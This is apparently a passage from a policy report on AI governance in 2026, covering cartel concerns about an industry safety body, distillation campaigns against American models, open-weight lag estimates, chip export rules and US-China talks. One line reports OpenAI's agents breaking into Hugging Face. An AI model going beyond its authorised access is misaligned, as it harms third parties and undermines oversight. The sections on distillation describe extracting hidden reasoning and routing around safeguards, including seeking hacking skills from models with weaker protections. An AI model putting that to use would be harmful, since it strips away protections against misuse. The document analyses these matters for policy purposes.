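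The President may not need Congress, because section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims (Felstead, 2025). But Trump has rejected a slowdown, so this option is unavailable for now.

### The cartel objection

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them", The Straits Times reported. Developers of open models similarly worry that SAFA will become an entry barrier they had no part in designing. A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model clears it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls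 the request for an exemption a ruse.

This worry has a precedent. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited about 230 new members to the association that wrote the code and paid for them to attend the meeting and vote, and the association kept plastic out. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest steel conduit producer, even though the code was a real safety standard and the association was open to anyone.

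SAFA's founders are also unusually close. Google supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, so two of the three share some profits.

The companies have some good replies. Hassabis would exempt start-ups, so at first his tests would burden only the largest developers, including his own. A cartel also needs to control most of the market. If the founders held back their models while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers kept releasing, customers could switch. A small voluntary SAFA would therefore be unlikely to work as a cartel, but that safeguard would disappear if Washington made its tests compulsory, because outsiders would then have to meet rules they did not write.

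Cohere signed the Paris call in November, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Gomez had objected to who would write the standards, so signing was consistent with his position.

SAFA's membership rules would show whether it is a safety body or a cartel. A safety body would let any developer join on published terms and choose which models to test by their capabilities, regardless of who made them. It would limit the founders' votes so that they could not outvote everyone else, give reasons for refusing a certificate, and allow appeals to someone outside the industry. A cartel would let the founders control admission. Leaving Meta and the open developers out of the first round would be harmful if the founders used that round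 to write benchmarks that the others must later meet, even though the exclusion looks generous.

The cost of reviews matters as much. If each review cost $20 million and a developer submitted five models a year, the $100 million bill would be 0.14 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at its September rate, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would charge OpenAI $70 million and the smaller company $500,000. A flat fee would therefore protect the incumbents, while a proportional levy would make them pay for most of the testing.

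Delay also hurts developers, so all of them should wait the same time for a result. An independent staff should keep submissions secret from the members, because rivals who learn that a model is under review can infer that its release is probably a month away.

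## The dispute over distillation

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still arguing about what a shared standards body should do, but they had been cooperating on distillation since at least April. In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. All three companies accuse competitors, mostly Chinese, of using their products this way to build rival models.

### How one model learns from another

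Suppose a small company wants a model that solves algebra problems and explains each step. It could pay math teachers to write 100,000 worked solutions at $5 per solution, or $500,000 in total. Or it could send the problems to a stronger model for one cent each, or $1,000 in total, and train its own model to write similar solutions. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student.

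Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller models that anyone can download. OpenAI sells tools that help customers distil its models for their own use, but its terms generally forbid using the outputs to build a competing product.

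The student doesn't need the teacher's weights, so even if a developer guards them perfectly, others can still copy much of the model's ability. The developer can't withhold the answers, because customers pay for them, but it can hide the private reasoning that a model writes before answering. That reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows how to reach an answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers only a summary of it. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a student can also learn from a teacher's judgments about which of several answers is best.

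Distillation passes on the teacher model's skills but not its refusals. OpenAI warns that a student model trained on harmless programming answers may learn skills that also help with hacking. The company training the student would have to choose to add its own safeguards.

### The accusations

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that on 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American developers. According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

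Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused more companies and reported much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
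|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

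The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ too much to compare one company with another.

Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. These claims are fairly specific, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so outsiders have to trust its interpretation.

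Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. It says the requests included security-camera footage from a user probably linked to the Chinese army and the internal plans of a Chinese technology company. If this is true, it could hurt the two developers more in China than any American ban, because their customers' secrets would have ended up on an American company's servers.

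OpenAI gave less evidence for its next public accusation. On 30 September it linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on two days. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical grounds for naming Moonshot. OpenAI withheld further details "for security reasons" and did not know whether one group was behind all of the activity.

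The US government has backed the companies. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six developers and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. But they mistakenly list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025.

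### The replies, and how much copying explains

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its underlying model had trained on web pages that might include AI-written text. Zhipu did not immediately answer Reuters's questions about Anthropic's claims.

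An accused company's silence is hard to interpret, since an innocent company might also see no point in arguing with a foreign competitor. The denials may not contradict the accusations, because a developer can use a rival's outputs at one stage of training and still do most of the work itself.

CNAS made the most careful outside attempt to judge how much the copying helped. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges of February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. CNAS concludes that each of the three companies took far more than that, even when the total is divided among them.

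That is fair for MiniMax and Moonshot but not for DeepSeek, which had less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If those were of average length, they came to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's own set. Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek is about 80 times higher, so the comparison would be quite different now.

The tokens were also cheap. At $10 per million, a plausible price for a strong model, the February total would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million. CNAS argues that such competitive companies would be unlikely to copy models if it weren't worthwhile. But at these prices, copying would be worthwhile even if it saved only a few weeks of work, so the argument doesn't show that Chinese developers depend on it.

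Measuring the effect of distillation directly would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders don't have the data to do this. CNAS also considers test scores, on which Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had copied the skills that are easiest to extract. But a company with limited money would concentrate on programming anyway, because customers pay for it.

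Better evidence may come in 2027. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If copying is the core of the Chinese strategy, Chinese developers' progress should slow noticeably. A small slowdown would be harder to interpret, since they can keep using the data they already have and can learn from one another's models.

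### Closing the door

Anthropic had already stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. It now also requires some suspicious users to prove their identity, and it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Quick bans limit how much each account can collect. At Alibaba's peak, some 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. At that rate, an account banned after two hours would yield about 70.

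Anthropic says these defences have led it to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million, which is small for a company with revenue of around $70 billion a year. The defences also affect honest customers. Anthropic puts its rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean hundreds of wrongly blocked requests in every million. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, and a customer suspected by mistake might never learn why the answers had become worse.

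When one developer tightens its defences, copiers turn to another developer's models. Anthropic watched Zhipu give up on extracting hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best public model, and turn to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker safeguards. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. Its sources said that Anthropic's new defences had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI. Nobody has published technical records supporting the report.

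American developers therefore have good reason to share what they find. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying. OpenAI also gave the Forum its findings about the July campaign and warned that other companies' models might have the same weakness. Outside researchers had independently found related flaws at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that summer and reported them to all three.

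The US government joined the dispute that month. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the State Department keep a public list of offenders and would authorise sanctions against them. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo promising to share intelligence with the companies and look for ways to punish foreign copiers. In June, CNAS was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

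### Why this was easier than slowing down

Suppose Moonshot is about to copy an OpenAI model, and the resulting product would take $200 million of sales from American developers, including $40 million from Anthropic. Warning OpenAI would cost Anthropic $1 million in staff time. The warning is worth sending if it has more than a one-in-40 chance of stopping the copy, even if OpenAI never returns the favour. By contrast, if Anthropic alone slowed its development, OpenAI would be one of the main winners.

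Cooperation was also easier because the target was outside the group. None of the three had to accept a limit on its own models or a penalty, or trust the others with its plans, since a list of suspicious accounts reveals little about what a company will release next.

The evidence was also easy to get. A developer can find a copier by searching its own traffic, and it can check another company's warning against the same records. Checking whether a rival has kept a promise to pace its development is harder, because the developer needs to know what is happening inside the rival's data centres. Delays in detection cause the pacing agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model to collapse. Here they are a nuisance, but they don't give any member of the group a reason to cheat.

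Still, the cooperation has gaps. CNAS found that uncertainty about antitrust law and a statute limiting what providers may disclose about their customers was slowing the exchange of signals. It recommends official guidance and a shared database of digital fingerprints, which would let companies match suspicious prompts without showing each other the text. xAI is not a member of the Forum, although the agencies list its Grok among the copied models. Cloud companies see much of the traffic, but they have less to lose from copying, and some also sell access to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't show their prompts to the model's developer, which protects both honest businesses and copiers.

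### Why a ban is weak across a border

The rule against distilling a competitor's model is mostly a clause in a private contract. If an American start-up broke it, OpenAI could sue in an American court and collect damages. Moonshot may have little property in the United States to seize. Chinese courts have no treaty obligation to enforce American judgments and do so only occasionally. OpenAI would also have to prove who was behind accounts opened under false names.

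Some of the alleged conduct is a crime as well as a breach of contract, since most countries outlaw the use of stolen payment cards and passwords. But prosecutors need the cooperation of the country where the suspects live. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that resold stolen access to its AI service, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

Developers can still cut off a customer, but this works only if the customer can't come back under another name. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the judge's record deters cheating because each trader has one identity. A Chinese developer can go through resellers, and CNAS describes a reseller that lists the cost of bans among its ordinary business expenses. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, and that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude,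 which it could do without an account.

The government's usual tools are also poorly suited to the problem. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List, but it does not currently treat a model's answers over the internet as an export it can control, so American companies might remain free to sell a listed company access to their models. CNAS recommends that the president issue an emergency order to close this gap, followed by financial sanctions if the copying continues. Sanctioning Alibaba would be a serious step for a government that had just opened talks on AI with Beijing.

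### American developers copied too

A common reply is that the American companies did the same thing themselves when they trained their models on books, newspapers and websites, mostly without asking. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, after a judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Lichtenberg (2026) described Anthropic's February accusations as part of a years-long debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

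Americans also distilled other people's models before distillation became a national security question. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* names Stanford's Alpaca as one of the first examples. Its makers trained it in 2023 on answers from an OpenAI model and published how they did it. CNAS counts distillation as adversarial only if it benefits a foreign adversary or a company controlled by one, so its definition would not cover an American company that did what Moonshot is accused of.

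The reply is a good argument against the idea that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself. A developer that thinks it may learn from a novelist without permission can't easily explain why nobody may learn from its chatbot. But the reply doesn't excuse using false identities and stolen cards or passing customers' private files to a competitor, which are the stronger part of Anthropic's case. A rule against only that conduct would be easier for Chinese developers to accept, since their own customers were among the people it harmed.

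## Open-weight models, chips and the spread of capability

Even if American developers stopped every foreign company from copying their models' answers, those companies could still improve by reading the developers' papers, hiring their former staff and renting the same chips. This spread of ability, called diffusion, limits what an agreement among the leading developers can achieve. A developer that slows down for safety keeps its lead only until a company outside the agreement catches up, so it needs to know how far behind those companies are.

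### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by finding how long ago the leaders' best model was no better than the follower's best model is now. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from China's Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, so researchers average it over time. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026 if an open-weight model counted as having caught up unless the closed model was clearly better, and six months if the open-weight model had to score higher.

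In April 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which have unpublished questions. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only two months behind. *How far behind are open models* similarly reports that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

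*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. In October, another test, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

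| Measured by | Followers | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Index of many benchmarks | 4, or 6 on the stricter count |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | The same index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
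| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

Some sources put the gap between US and Chinese AI close to zero. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found in the spring that the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. But a small percentage gap can amount to many months of progress. GPT-5.5 scored only about 5 per cent higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI released it more than eight months later.

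Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, shows how much the choice of test matters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. A week later the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the best American models ran arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. But in one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed before.

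All these figures are measured from public releases, but American developers often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to account for this. The figures also describe past gaps. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. At the old speed, a follower would need more than 11 months to match Anthropic's last six months of progress. Followers also use AI in their research, so they would probably need less time than that.

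### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba models for customer support, and the delivery company DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

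SpaceX, which makes Grok and rents chips to Anthropic, completed its purchase of Cursor in August, acquiring a product built on a Chinese model. Cursor told the committees that it would look into phasing out such models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Nobody knows how common this is. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are the people most likely to shop around, so the share across the economy may be lower. The committees worry that the figure instead understates the share, because OpenRouter has no record of companies running downloaded models on their own machines.

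They also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but that figure compares models of different quality. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, its nearest American equal, and found that V4 Pro cost from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more, depending on the benchmark. An American company can therefore often buy similar ability at home for a similar price. But it can't download GPT-5.4 mini, alter it and run it on its own computers, and Airbnb told the committees that it valued the flexibility to do so.

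The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to give American open-weight developers public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training, which would be a form of permitted distillation. Uren likes the idea of an American alternative but finds the account of the risks "a bit handwavy", since the committees warn of dangers that ordinary security tests might miss without showing that any exist.

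### How ability travels

Downloading a model is the quickest way to acquire its abilities. Anysphere started from Moonshot's finished model and avoided the cost of pretraining its own. Published methods spread nearly as easily, and they pass in both directions between Chinese and American developers. American developers, for example, use techniques that DeepSeek and others invented.

Developers also need less and less computation to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on the index in March 2023. DeepSeek used about a fifth as many to train V3.2, which scored 146 in December 2025. Followers can also wait for prices to fall. According to ChinaTalk, leading developers pay a premium for new training data and for practice environments, in which a model learns by attempting tasks, and suppliers often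 sell the same goods more widely and at lower prices some months later. The House committees worry about American data-labelling companies that sell to Chinese developers.

The movement of researchers seems to spread less capability across the Pacific than these other channels do. Some researchers who worked in the United States now lead Chinese teams, among them Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips to offer for experiments. However, China has the larger supply of new talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there, and more of them are staying, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's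 AI runs on American chips*.

According to CNAS, Chinese developers get chips through smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and China's own production. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. If the study is right, the patterns identify the type of chip but not its location. A developer could have smuggled the chips into China or rented them in Malaysia, and until November 2026 many companies thought renting was legal.

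A channel for spreading capability narrows the gap between followers and leaders only if it helps followers more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if both sides learn the same technique, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. It also says that copying the leaders' methods or training on their outputs mainly helps a follower catch up, and that a follower would have to innovate faster than the leaders to overtake them.

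The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how ability has grown with compute in the past, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, and that unauthorised distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that gap. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because followers also gain from cheaper data, leaked ideas and theft.

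### How long the leaders could slow down

Suppose the leaders are G months of progress ahead. They slow to speed p while outsiders keep moving at speed s, where 1 is the normal speed. The gap shrinks by s − p every month, so it closes after

G/(s − p) months.

With G = 6 and s = 1, a complete pause (p = 0) could last 6 months before the outsiders drew level, and a slowdown to half speed could last 12. This is the calculation behind Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. The outsiders correspond to the rival in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, which is a firm that races whatever the other does.

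The assumption that s stays at 1 is doubtful if followers learn from leaders. Let k be the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leaders' progress. When the leaders slow to p, the followers slow to 1 − k(1 − p), and the gap closes after

G/((1 − k)(1 − p)) months.

| Share that depends on the leaders (k) | Full pause, G = 6 | Half speed, G = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 12 months |
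| 0.25 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0.75 | 24 months | 48 months |

Nobody has measured k. In August, MTS Live's *America First* proposed measuring it and suggested that slowing American developers alone might slow everyone, though it called this speculation. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. These estimates allow a rough calculation: if Chinese developers needed 13.5 months to close a seven-month gap without the leaders' help, k would be about 0.5.

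That is probably too favourable to the leaders at first, because their existing models could still be copied during a pause. Followers might catch up nearly as fast as before and slow down only when they had nothing left to learn. If the leaders fear losing first place, they may have a year or more. But if they fear that a dangerous ability will reach people who put no safeguards on it, followers only have to catch up for that to happen, and the simple formula gives the better estimate.

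A developer that slows down by giving up compute may also lose less of its lead than one might expect. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months. A developer that moved half of its chips to safety work would then lose about three months of its lead, not half of it.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would let developers keep building models but make them wait longer to release them. If American developers held each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy during that time, and the real gap might not shrink. But the rule would also give each American developer more time to hide its best model from the others, which would make a pacing agreement among them harder to sustain.

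### Dozens of developers

Only a few American companies are at the frontier, but Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns near the top. One defector is enough to undo an agreement, as with Oye's embargo. If each party had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping the agreement, all of them would keep it 86 per cent of the time with three developers, and 21 per cent of the time with thirty.

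Each additional developer also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The same arrangement at thirty developers would need 180 people with rare skills, some of whom would have to work in countries that might not admit them.

Two things make coordination less hopeless. A developer that breaks an agreement matters only if it can get near the frontier, and few have enough chips to do that. Chinese developers also have a common authority, because Beijing can give orders to all of them. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would make each government responsible for its own companies, and it would depend on how far the two governments trusted each other.

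Open weights weaken even that arrangement. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can train the model further, as Anysphere did, and no government has a list of who downloaded it.

### Chips, and who may use them

The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the best, by agreeing to let approved Chinese companies buy it. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, and charged a 25 per cent tariff. Beijing then held up the imports to make its companies less dependent on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips ended up in storage in Hong Kong.

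On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping AI chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter and gave no reason for the change, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

Renting computing time was the bigger loophole. Chinese companies could not import the best chips, so data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought them and sold computing time to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how those countries became top-ten importers of AI chips.

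On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this, which it expected to take effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power.
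2. Renting through an intermediary counts, as do linked data centres that share the work.
3. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, it needs permission then.
4. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.
5. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company that files monthly reports.

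The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The SpaceX data centre that Anthropic rents in Memphis is 300 times as large. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, about 40 per cent of the rated speed, 750 chips would take more than seven months to complete a training run of that size.

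The new rule also requires sellers to collect records of who owns a data centre's customers. An agreement to limit training would need much the same records, so the rule could make such an agreement easier to check. But the new rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of some model weights.

The United States has also tried to organise its suppliers. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of states that promise to cooperate on the supply of minerals, chips and computing for AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore were early members, and India joined in February 2026. The declaration is not binding, and the new licences apply to Singapore even though it is a member.

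On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a model through a website or programming interface. It exempts technology already made public through papers or open releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Beijing is therefore tightening control over what Chinese companies sell abroad, but leaving downloads, the main way their models reach foreign users, largely unrestricted.

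### Whether the controls work

The best evidence that the American controls work is the 16-fold gap in compute. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that shortages of both chips and capital hold Chinese developers back, so the controls can't explain the whole gap. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, thought the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Lau has an interest in the matter, but Tencent would have less reason to complain if it could easily get around the rule.

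However, the lag has not clearly grown. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four in early 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank over roughly the same period. One explanation is that export controls worked and distillation made up the difference. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* offers another, arguing that the controls can slow a whole industry more easily than they can stop a single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough to train one strong model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and customers.

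Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, expects Chinese models to fall as much as nine months behind. If that happens in 2027, it will be hard to tell why, because the American developers tightened their defences against distillation only a few months before the government moved against rented chips.

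A longer lead would let the leaders slow down for longer, if they were willing to use it. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and got no clear answer. They kept pointing to other Chinese advantages, such as electricity and numbers of engineers, that matter little at the frontier. If no lead is ever large enough, even effective chip controls will not produce a slowdown. The controls also give China less reason to join one, since it would be accepting limits from a government that was denying it chips.

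### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on very little so far. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

The channel could be the more useful of the two. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could not tell for days whose they were. If agents from an American company got into a Chinese ministry in the same way, Beijing might well mistake it for an attack by the American government, and someone in Washington would need to be able to explain quickly.

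The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, a few days after the new chip rule and after China's commerce ministry had promised "countermeasures", as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement included this.

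None of these agreements covers how fast companies develop models or what they publish. They do extend an understanding from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes that both governments apply the same principle to biological threats that AI makes worse. That is a sensible next step because a pandemic would hurt both countries, and neither would give up a commercial advantage by guarding against one. A joint limit on frontier AI development would be much harder. IFP thinks the United States should do some preparation in case it needs to slow AI down, but warns that "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many policies.

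### What Chinese developers have promised

Besides Zhipu's promise at Seoul, Chinese developers have made safety commitments at home, including a set that 17 companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed through an industry alliance in December 2024. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and put staff in charge of safety. The promises are voluntary, like the American ones. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared them with Western commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025).

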